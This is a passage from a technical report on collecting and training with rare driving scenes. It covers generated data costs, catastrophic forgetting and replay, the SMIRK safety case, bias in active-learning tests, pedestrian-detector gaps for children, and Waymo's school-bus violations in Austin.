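| Realism | Real sensor data and real behaviour | Possible artefacts and implausible behaviour |
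| Variety | Every encounter differs | New surroundings, but objects based on a few examples |
| Control | Only what happened | Object, position and weather on request |
| Unforeseen cases | Can turn up | Someone usually has to specify them |

The labels that come with generated video are less reliable than labels on real video. When Cheng and colleagues had a vision-language model check M4World's output, 90.6% of the boxes contained an object of the right class, compared with 95.4% in real videos, and 59.1% of the objects matched their written description, compared with 75.4% in real videos. A detector trained on labels for missing objects learns to report things that aren't there, so someone has to check the clips.

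Behaviour in generated scenes must also be realistic. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators guided towards "danger" can produce implausible scenes, so progress on synthetic tests may not reduce risk on real roads. It also notes that no standard way yet exists to measure how well synthetic data covers the long tail or improves closed-loop safety.

The last row of the table matters most for safety. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua distinguish discovering a failure from resolving it, and generation mainly helps with resolving it. For example, Mobileye's Genario supplies more examples after Meteor has identified a weakness. OpenLongTail is partly an exception because it makes other people's dashcam videos usable, and these may show events that no developer would have specified.

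### What 500 found scenes and 5,000 generated ones might cost

Suppose a team wants clips of ladders lying in the road. It can find 500 real ones, or find 20 and generate 5,000 from them. The generation speed below comes from M4World, and the other figures are assumptions for illustration:

- A car meets such a ladder once in 200 hours, and the team has 200,000 hours of recordings, with about 1,000 encounters.
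- A search finds half of them, and one in ten of its results is correct. It costs $0.05 per recorded hour.
- Reviewing a clip takes a minute at $30 an hour. Labelling a ten-second clip costs $50.
- Adapting the generator to ladders costs $8,000.
- Reviewers accept 60% of the generated clips, roughly the share of M4World's objects that matched their description. The team therefore has to generate 8,333.
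- Eight GPUs generate 2.3 frames a second at low resolution, each clip has 100 frames, and a GPU costs $2 an hour.

| | Finding 500 | Generating 5,000 from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the recordings | $10,000 | $400 |
| Reviewing the search results | $2,500 | $100 |
| Labelling real clips | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| Adapting the generator | – | $8,000 |
| Generating clips | – | $1,600 |
| Reviewing generated clips | – | $4,200 |
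| **Total** | **$37,500** | **$15,300** |
| Per clip | $75 | $3 |
| Per real encounter | $75 | $765 |

Generating costs less than half as much and yields ten times as many clips, but all of those clips derive from 20 real encounters. The cost comparison depends heavily on whether the recordings already exist. If the team had to pay $30 for each hour of driving, finding 500 ladders would cost another $6 million and finding 20 would cost another $240,000. But the team can search one archive for many kinds of object, while it would have to adapt the generator again for each.

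For $15,300, the team could find and label about 200 real ladders. Generating scenes is the better use of that money only if 5,000 variations on 20 ladders improve the detector more than 200 different real ladders would. The team could find out by training one detector on each set and testing both on real ladders from encounters in neither set.

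## VLM-C4L: training on rare scenes without forgetting common ones

Once a team has collected rare scenes, it has to train a model on them that already handles ordinary roads. Developers often fine-tune that model, which means continuing its training on the new data instead of starting again. This takes less computation, but the model can get worse at things it used to do well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

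It happens because the same weights handle common and rare scenes. If rare scenes make up a share q of the fine-tuning data, training minimises

L = (1 − q) L_common + q L_rare,

where each L is the model's average error on that kind of scene. When q is 1, errors on common scenes cost nothing, so training can overwrite whatever they depend on. An unusual mixture also changes what the model expects. Suppose that one in ten blurred upright shapes is a pedestrian in ordinary driving, but one in two is in the fine-tuning set. The model learns to give such shapes a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the car may start braking for posts.

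Both effects occur in driving research. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on predicting where road users will go, notes that attempts to improve accuracy on rare cases can reduce it on common ones. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), fine-tuning a Cityscapes model on images of night, snow, rain and fog overwrote much of what the model had learnt in good conditions.

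### How VLM-C4L chooses and replays images

VLM-C4L, a method published in 2025, counters this with replay: it mixes a small "core set" of older images into the new training data. One round works like this:

1. *Find corner cases.* CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into the same feature space, compares each image with a description such as a vehicle hidden by glare. It gives the image a confidence between 0 and 1, and people check the results.
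2. *Split them.* Images with high and low confidence go in equal proportions into the training, validation and test sets, so the detector trains on both typical and borderline examples.
3. *Augment the training images* by blurring, brightening, rotating, scaling and flipping them.
4. *Fine-tune* the detector on these images together with the core set, which starts as 10,000 Waymo images.
5. *Update the core set* with new images on which the retrained detector is still unsure, then move on to the next kind of corner case.

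For step 5, the detector processes N altered copies of an image. The uncertainty is

σ = 1 − m/N,

where m is the number of copies that get the most common answer. If five of ten copies come out as "vehicle", three as "pedestrian" and two as "cyclist", σ is 0.5. That is above the threshold of 0.4, so the image joins the core set. An image with eight matching answers has a σ of 0.2 and stays out. The core set therefore gains borderline fog images but not typical ones, and later rounds could erode the detector's grasp of ordinary fog.

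### What it gained and what it cost

The researchers tested two detectors, Sparse R-CNN and Cascade-DETR, that had already been trained on Waymo's images. They took 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA, and used 40% of each set for training. Waymo's 199,938 validation images represented the old conditions. The table gives AP in per cent.

| Detector | Fine-tuning | Waymo | Glare | Fog |
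|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse R-CNN | None | 36.4 | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| | Random split | 34.6 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| | CLIP-guided split | 34.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| | Random split, augmentation | 34.8 | 29.7 | 27.3 |
| | VLM-C4L | 34.7 | 32.5 | 30.7 |
| Cascade-DETR | None | 35.5 | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| | Random split | 34.5 | 18.3 | 16.9 |
| | CLIP-guided split | 34.8 | 21.6 | 19.1 |
| | Random split, augmentation | 31.5 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
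| | VLM-C4L | 33.3 | 30.4 | 24.9 |

Sparse R-CNN's AP more than doubled in glare but fell 1.7 points on Waymo's images, where Cascade-DETR's fell 2.2. These losses are small, but they affect nearly every trip. If AP points count equally in all conditions, Sparse R-CNN improves overall only if glare makes up more than roughly 9% of driving, and Cascade-DETR only above roughly 16%. A developer might still accept the losses if missed detections in glare are more likely to injure someone.

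Augmentation produced the largest single gain in glare for both detectors, and the CLIP-guided split added another 2.8 points for each. Even that comparison is uncertain because the split also determines the test set, so the random and guided results may come from different test images.

Some of the improvement may come from the detectors adapting to CODA's cameras, which differ from Waymo's, rather than from learning to handle glare or fog. Testing on CODA images taken in clear weather would have helped separate the two effects.

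The published comparison also doesn't include fine-tuning on the corner cases alone, so we can't tell from it how much forgetting the core set prevented. The researchers froze the part of each detector that extracts image features, which itself limits forgetting. They did vary the size of the core set for Sparse R-CNN, without augmentation. The second column is based on the assumption that the detector trained on the glare and fog images together.

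| Core images | Rare share of training images | Waymo | Glare | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 33% | 34.6 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| 10,000 | 13% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20,000 | 7% | 35.4 | 19.1 | 20.7 |

Including more old images helps the detector stay accurate on common scenes but limits its improvement on rare ones. Going from the largest core set to the smallest raised the detector's score in glare by 7.7 points and lowered its score on Waymo's images by 0.8. The researchers chose 10,000 images as a compromise, though a team that cared mostly about glare could reasonably have chosen 3,000.

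Replay also needs good images. In the Cityscapes experiment, the researchers replayed generated images instead of stored ones, and the model forgot even more than with plain fine-tuning. They blame badly generated images and their wrong labels.

### Forgetting what pretraining taught

In pretraining, vision-language models learn from internet pictures, which show far more geese and fallen ladders than driving recordings do. Fine-tuning on driving data can erase that knowledge. Mao, Wang and colleagues measured this loss in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026). They combined 15 sources into a training set of 180,000 scenes with more than 900,000 questions and answers, and picked rare scenes for a test set by counting words.

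A language model lists the elements in each scene's description, such as "police officer" or "traffic light". Each element e then gets a rarity of

r(e) = log((N + a)/(n_e + a)),

where N is the number of images, n_e the number that contain e, and a a small constant that keeps the formula usable when n_e is zero. With N = 180,000 and a negligible, an element in 18 images scores about 9.2 and one in 90,000 images about 0.7.

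Adding up these values would favour long lists, since fourteen common elements at 0.7 outscore one very rare element. The sum is therefore multiplied by a length correction,

(k + 1) / (k(1 − b + b n/n̄) + 1),

where n is the number of objects in the image, n̄ the average over all images, and k and b set the strength. Take k = 1.5, b = 0.75 and an average of five objects. An image with one rare element and four common ones sums to 12.0, and the correction leaves it there. An image with the same rare element and nine common ones sums to 15.5, but the correction lowers it to 10.7.

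Unlike Waymo's density score, this method gives a readable reason for each choice. But it counts only the elements a description mentions, and it treats each one separately. A tree lying across the road scores low if the description lists only "tree" and "road". The length correction also ranks a rare object at a busy junction below the same object on an empty street, although the junction may well be more dangerous.

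Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25% of images, had a vision-language model describe them afresh, and corrected the descriptions by hand. They kept 1,000 images for testing. A language model then judged whether each tested model had clearly perceived (1 point), vaguely perceived (0.5) or missed (0) every noteworthy object. The average is the model's recall, and

retention = recall after fine-tuning / recall before fine-tuning.

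Nine published driving models retained between 30% and 74% of their base models' recall of rare objects, although the paper's recall figures give 26% for the lowest, WiseAD. RecogDrive-8B retained the most, but its recall still fell from 55.2 to 41.3. Its score on traffic questions rose from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the loss.

Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduces forgetting. RecogDrive, which used 13 datasets, fits that view, but WiseAD used three and did worse than models that used one. The published models also differ in size, starting point and training method. A closer comparison, with the same starting model and the same remedy for forgetting, gave 79.0% on the new 15-source collection and 76.0% on an earlier eight-source one. That difference of three percentage points suggests that variety may help, but only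 a little.

Retention may also overstate how much a model forgets. The judge only reads what the model writes, and driving datasets could teach a model to mention fewer objects. A model that still recognises a goose but no longer mentions it would count as having forgotten it. Asking directly about each object would help to distinguish forgetting from omission.

### What the remedies recover

Mao and colleagues' remedy, the Driving Expert Adapter, keeps the original weights fixed and adds several small modules for different driving situations, a network that selects among them, and learnt prompts suited to the type of question. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains one small set of added weights. All versions start from Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

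| Version | Recall of rare objects | Retention | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Driving modules without learnt prompts | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| Driving Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

Full fine-tuning reduced recall by 13.2 points, and the adapter cut that loss by 5.4 points, about two fifths. The adapter also gave the best answers to traffic questions. LoRA caused as much forgetting as full fine-tuning here and made those answers worse, so training fewer weights does not necessarily prevent forgetting. The adapter leaves the original weights intact, but its modules still change the output enough to lose a fifth of the recall.

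Tang and colleagues got more from a simpler step. After fine-tuning their small model on ordinary driving, they blended its weights with the original ones. Blending alone raised accuracy on inserted rare objects from 32.4% to 53.0%, slightly above the original model's 50.3%, while accuracy on ordinary driving fell only from 58.3% to 55.9%. Blending needs no older data, which is useful when the pretraining data isn't public.

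Removing the other vehicles from the scenes raised the original model's score from 48.7% to 52.0% but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 34.6% to 30.2%. The fine-tuned model had apparently learnt to rely more on the surrounding traffic than on the object in the road, which may be why it did worse. It did worst not only on edited images but also on 75 real photographs of corner cases, where it scored 30.7%, compared with 49.3% for the original and 52.0% for the blend.

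### How large a share should rare data have?

These results support keeping some old data in the mix when fine-tuning, but not any particular share. The best-known figure comes from language models, where Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* that 1% pretraining data in the mix is enough to prevent most forgetting. In VLM-C4L's preferred setting, old images made up about 87% of the mix.

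Bethune and colleagues' own formula shows why the 1% may not carry over. They predict the model's error on its pretraining data after fine-tuning as

L = L₀ + A D^β / ((1 + Bp) N)^α + E,

where L₀ is the error before fine-tuning, D the amount of new data, N the size of the model and p the share of old data. The other letters are constants that they fitted separately for each subject. With those constants, a p of 1% removes 96% of the middle term for mathematics exercises but only about half for Wikipedia. Small models and large amounts of new data make forgetting worse. The formula also predicts an average error, which could hardly register the loss of a few rare objects.

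Small amounts of rare data can be harmless. Cheng and colleagues added generated clips of tree-hauling trucks to real recordings, at 1% of the mixture, and ordinary detection held steady. Gao and colleagues got their best driving results with a much larger share, 20% takeover data. We can't infer much from either figure about a detector that has to learn fifty new kinds of object at once.

The best mixture also changes with the budget, as Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*. They grouped driving clips by city and used short training runs to estimate the gain from adding n clips of each group as

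a(1 − e^(−n/τ)),

where a is the most the group can contribute and τ sets how slowly the gain levels off. Their program always takes the next clip from the group with the largest expected gain. If one group has a = 4 and τ = 300, and another a = 8 and τ = 2,000, the first 361 clips all come from the group that levels off sooner, even though the other has more to offer in the end.

In the experiment, the program first chose clips from Boston and Singapore, then switched mostly to Pittsburgh after about 500 clips. It added Las Vegas clips only after about 2,500, when the expected gains from the other three cities had levelled off. With 4,000 added clips, the planner's driving score was 84.3, versus 80.4 with random selection and 73.5 with uncertainty-based selection. On a smaller, more difficult collection, adding the clips on which the planner did worst worked about as well up to 800 clips,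 then fell behind. A team that always collects the clips its planner currently handles worst may do well at first but later need a broader mix.

In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept all 85,000 real scenes and varied only the synthetic ones. They sorted scenes into 64 groups and, over five rounds of training and testing, added more synthetic scenes from the groups they expected to help most. The table gives driving scores for one planner, TransFuser.

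| Synthetic scenes added | Difficult test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 81.5 |
| 237,000, unselected | 30.2 | 84.4 |
| 50,000, selected | 31.5 | 84.1 |
| 100,000, selected | 33.3 | 84.5 |

In this comparison, even the unselected synthetic scenes helped on both tests, although Ruan and colleagues write that adding all available synthetic data often makes models worse. In the best run, more than half of the training data was synthetic, and ordinary driving still improved. They trained each planner from scratch on the whole mixture, so it had no earlier skill to overwrite. A high share of unusual data seems less risky in that setup than in a short round of fine-tuning.

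A developer can also adjust the share of old data during training. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a paper on heart ultrasound, measures after each pass through the data how far the model has fallen below its best score on each earlier task. If the average drop grows, the next pass gives more weight to old data. The same method could work for driving, but it can only respond to drops that show up on the old test sets. If those sets contain hardly any cyclists at night, the model can forget these cyclists without triggering extra replay.

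## SMIRK: what a safety case asks of a dataset

Careful mixing limits what a detector forgets, but the developer still has to decide whether the retrained detector is safe enough to use. Carmakers justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outsiders rarely get to read one, but in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They also released 185 GB of images and labels.

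### Known and unknown hazards

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. But a detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which come from gaps in a system's capabilities or specification.

In the process Borg and colleagues describe, developers test whether the system handles known hazardous scenarios and change it if it doesn't. They also search for unknown ones and add each one they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazard that is still unknown, and accept the system only if that risk is small enough. Searches by rarity or disagreement can help find unknown scenarios, but they are much less useful for the final estimate, which needs data that represent ordinary driving.

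ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a newer document specific to AI that sets out a life cycle for datasets. A team first analyses how flaws in the data could cause harm and turns the results into requirements. The team then designs and builds the dataset, checks it against those requirements (verification), checks that it suits its purpose (validation) and maintains it. A later chapter covers data from cars on the road, and the validation and approval that a retrained model needs before it goes back into those cars. An active learning loop that only selects, labels and retrains leaves out much of this.

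The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but ISO started on a working draft of its successor on July 3, 2026, and marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on February 10, 2026. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, on the quality of data for high-risk AI, doesn't apply directly to cars. The European Commission only has to take it into account when writing new vehicle-approval rules. For the systems it does cover, Article 10 applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

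### From a brake to a dataset

SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one in less than four seconds, a detector called YOLOv5s checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few simple rules catch impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian and the detection passes both checks, the car brakes.

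The operational design domain, the conditions for which the team designed the system, is deliberately tiny:

- a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with clear markings;
- a clear day with the sun overhead;
- a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic;
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The team identified two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The team therefore set limits for both. Within 50 metres, SMIRK may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, and within 80 metres it may produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images. To limit misses in quick succession, they also required that in 99% of five-frame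 sequences, SMIRK miss a pedestrian no more than once.

From these and other safety requirements, Borg and colleagues derived 20 requirements for the data. The table shows some of the links.

| What SMIRK must do | What the data must contain | What the team generated |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise people whatever they look like | Every type of pedestrian in the domain | Eight figures |
| Recognise upright people in any pose | All viewing angles, and paces from standing to running | Seven crossing angles and four speeds |
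| Locate a person to within 50 cm | Distances from 10 to 100 m, and label boxes at most 10% too large | Starting points every 10 m, with boxes computed by the simulator |
| Reject objects unlike the training data | Other objects that could appear on the road | Spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders |

Each figure went through 616 scripted scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it, and each shape through 20. Writing the requirements down makes it possible to check the result against them, and two gaps show up. The slowest figure in the scripts walks at one metre per second, so the dataset contains nobody standing still, although the requirement includes standing people. (Three of the later driving tests did include a stationary pedestrian, and SMIRK braked each time.)

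The other gap is that a balanced dataset can still produce an unbalanced training set. The team compared its dataset with Swedish accident statistics and settled on 50% men, 37.5% women and 12.5% children across all eight figures, close to the shares in fatal accidents but with more women. To keep near-identical pictures out of the tests, the team put each figure into only one part of the data. This is good practice, but it left the detector to train on two men, one woman and no children.

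### The check that rejected a construction worker

SMIRK's second network is an autoencoder, which compresses a picture to 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. It learnt to do this on the training pictures, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. If the mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as out-of-distribution and doesn't brake for it.

Without this check, SMIRK would have failed one of its requirements. Engineers who had not built the detector ran the final test on three new figures and two new shapes. The detector alone produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, twice the limit. The check reduced this to 0.015% and rejected every cube and pyramid.

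It also rejected people. The next table counts the pictures in which SMIRK missed a person, at any distance.

| Figure | Pictures | Missed by the detector | Missed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

The check added 2,762 misses, 92% of which involved the construction worker. The autoencoder had trained only on people in casual or business clothes, so work clothes probably differed too much from its training data. All of the added misses were within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent.

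Across all three figures, SMIRK missed the pedestrian in 3.2% of pictures within 50 metres, below the limit of 7%. But the figures went through the same scenarios, so each appears in about 29,000 pictures at that range, and SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of them. Borg and colleagues repeated the requirement tests only for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case. They report that SMIRK missed the child in 0.81% of pictures within 50 metres, since nearly all the other misses were more than 80 metres away. The same test for the construction worker would have given a result above the limit.

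The limit on repeated misses has a similar problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With the check, SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

SMIRK's check prevents braking for unfamiliar objects, which Waymo's search would instead select for labeling. Once the check rejects an object, that object stays rejected in all later frames. A developer could use the same score for both purposes by also sending rejected objects to annotators. Adding construction workers to the training data might then remove most of these misses, though nobody has tried this with SMIRK.

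Tests of the whole system didn't reveal the problem. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker. It avoided 23 collisions. In the other two drives, the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop.

Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the safety argument would carry over to one. The simulator's catalogue had no girls and no female road workers. All pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes shared another, so the radar results may be unrealistic. They also point out a weakness of synthetic data. A detector learns what a pedestrian is partly from everything else in the pictures, and a simulator leaves out the dustbins, signposts and shadows of real roads unless someone adds them.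 SMIRK's detector could not tell people from simple shapes until pictures of cylinders were added, and how to specify such negative examples remains an open question.

### Why hard scenes can't measure overall safety

SMIRK's scripts cover distances, angles and speeds evenly, not in proportion to how often they occur on country roads, so its miss rates apply to the scripted scenes rather than to a typical drive. Active learning distorts the proportions much further because it picks scenes for their difficulty.

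*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) analyses this distortion. A fixed model's average error on randomly chosen data is an unbiased estimate of its overall error. On actively chosen data, the average is usually too high. Suppose a pool has 10,000 scenes with one pedestrian each, and the detector misses the pedestrian in half of the 100 hard scenes and 1% of the 9,900 easy ones. A team that tests on equal numbers of hard and easy scenes would measure a miss rate of about 25.5%, while the rate across the whole pool is about 1.5%.

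| | Hard scenes missed | Easy scenes missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 50 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 149 / 10,000 = 1.49% |
| Test set | 50 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 51 / 200 = 25.5% |
| Test set, reweighted | 50, each counted once | 1, counted 99 times | 149 / 10,000 = 1.49% |

Reweighting works because each easy scene in the test set represents 99 in the pool. These weights restore the scenes' original frequencies, whereas the weights in the relevance-weighted IoU reflect how much a mistake matters.

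The corrected figure is right on average, but it can be far off in a single test. Here, two thirds of it comes from one missed scene. A random 100 easy scenes have a better than one-in-three chance of containing no miss, which would make the estimate 0.5%. Two misses would make it 2.48%. The most precise estimate from 200 scenes would come from testing about 190 easy ones and 10 hard ones, nearly the opposite of what active learning would choose.

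Active learning picks scenes one after another, and the probabilities change as it goes. For this case, Farquhar and colleagues derive a weight for the scene picked at step m,

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1),

where N is the size of the pool, M the number of scenes that people will label and q the probability with which the method picked this scene at that step. If every remaining scene was equally likely, v is 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 200, a first scene that was ten times as likely as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.12, and one that was half as likely gets 1.98.

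The correction fully removes the bias only if every scene in the pool had some chance of selection. Taking the N highest scores or using fixed search rules breaks this condition. No weighting can turn the scenes in WOD-E2E into an estimate for all of Waymo's driving, because a scene that matched no rule and no search could not be included. As an easy remedy, Farquhar and colleagues suggest occasionally picking a scene at random and otherwise using the selection score. The developer has to plan for this and record the probabilities, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

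In their experiments, the weights helped when training a simple linear model but slightly hurt a neural network trained on images of handwritten digits. They explain that a large network fits its training data too closely, which makes its error look too low, while hard examples make it look too high. These effects partly cancel out, and the weights correct only the second. They do recommend the weights for testing a finished model, because it has not trained on the test data.

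A selected test set can also distort comparisons between models. For example, the advantage of NVIDIA's selected training images shrank on test images that experts had chosen. Hard scenes are still useful for finding faults and checking repairs, but measuring how often a detector fails requires a random sample, or at least one with known selection probabilities.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

A system that passes every trial in a random sample may still fail on other inputs. If it fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

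SMIRK braked in all 25 drives towards a pedestrian and in another 25 with slightly altered numbers. Even if these had been 50 random encounters, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 6%. The final test used 208,884 pictures, but they came from fewer than 1,900 scripted runs with three human figures. Successive frames of one run are not independent trials, and 616 runs with the same construction worker are not really independent either.

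The rule also gives little information about a particular corner case. Suppose a system always fails in a kind of scene that makes up one in 10,000 encounters, and never fails elsewhere. It would have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 random trials. A developer has to search for examples of such cases and test the system on them separately.

### Children and adults

Averaging over three figures hid SMIRK's result for the construction worker. Averages can also hide such results with real pictures. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight published pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images, and its 2024 version reports results by age, gender and skin tone. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children.

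The overall miss rate is 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults, because children make up only 2.9% of the labels. Even if the detectors had missed every child, it would have been only 26.0%.

Higher overall accuracy did not remove the gap between adults and children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, more than five times the rate. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. A developer who chose between them by overall accuracy would pick the better detector for both groups but would not know how many children it still misses.

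The detectors missed 63.2% of children at night, compared with 41.3% by day, although judging from the percentages, there were probably only 71 children in the night images. They missed men and women at almost the same rate by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average difference between skin tones was small and not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues think size may explain much of the age gap, since children fill fewer pixels. That fits the results for SMIRK, which missed the child mostly at long range. But Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the picture, so it's unclear how much of the gap size explains. If it explains the whole gap, more pictures of small, distant people of any age might help as much as more pictures of children, and a sharper camera might help more than either.

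They also randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap remained. This shows that the proportions in the test set don't explain the gap, but it doesn't test whether a shortage of children in the training data caused it, because the detectors stayed the same. All of the labelled people were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so the miss rates are probably higher for people who are further away or half hidden.

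These are research detectors that run on single images, and a car that combines cameras with lidar may do much better. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found this weakness in the leading methods of its time, which were clearly worse at detecting children.

Testing each group separately takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 0.1% for children takes 3,000 independent encounters with children without a miss. At the share of children in these datasets, a random sample would need about 102,000 pedestrians to contain that many. A team can find them sooner by searching its recordings for children, and this doesn't bias the children's miss rate as long as the search is equally likely to find children the detector misses and children it detects. School locations and times of day could guide the search, though they would favour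 children near schools. A search based on the detector's output would not work, because the children it misses would never enter the test set.

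## Waymo and the school buses of Austin: targeted data in deployment

A good average can hide a specific weakness in a fleet on the road, as it did in SMIRK's tests. Waymo reports that its robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but from autumn 2025 they repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software, issued a recall and collected new data with buses from the school district in Austin, Texas. The violations continued, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is investigating why.

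American school buses have flashing red lights and a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers, including oncoming drivers on an undivided road, to stop and wait until the signals are off.

### The November update and the December recall

Waymo traces the problem to a software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of its fleet in mid-September. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a traffic ticket for it.

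That month, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason. On October 30, Waymo decided to send out a fix before its next regular release. It installed the fix in stages between November 5 and November 17.

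Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10. The remedy was the software update that Waymo had already finished installing three weeks earlier. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all from between September 25 and November 14.

Austin ISD counted more violations. Its lawyers' letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

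The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours. A Waymo statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions".

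Staging a known problem is the most direct way to collect targeted data, since nobody has to search millions of miles of logs for examples. It can also produce a lot of data quickly. If both cars recorded ten frames a second throughout, each camera position on the cars would have yielded 288,000 frames. But those frames would show only seven buses in one parking lot, without the cross traffic, bends and hills that can hide a stop arm on a real street.

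Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said that Waymo's cars had "another two or three violations" after the session. Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". These violations don't show that the new data was useless. Waymo had installed the recall update before the session, so the data can't have contributed to it. In January the company said it was still "reviewing these learnings", and it would have had to label the recordings, retrain its models and test them before the data could improve any car's driving.

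The same statement mentions "material improvement" since the software update but gives no error rates. Without a test of the software before and after training on the new recordings, outsiders can't tell how much the session helped.

### Did the update reduce the violations?

By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its November letter. That is about 0.6 a week, down from 1.5, but the eight weeks included Thanksgiving and the Christmas holidays. If school was in session for about five of those weeks, the rate was roughly one a week. At the old rate, there was about a one-in-four chance of five violations or fewer in five school weeks, so these numbers are too small to show whether the update helped.

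The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce safety rules, opened its own investigation in January. It later added an incident from March 25, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the recall remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the remedy failed.

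The fix could have prevented many violations even though more than half of the total came after it, because the period after the fix was much longer. Only eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the update, while the following year had about 35 weeks of school. If equal numbers of violations had occurred in both periods, the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three quarters. Waymo's fleet also grew during that year.

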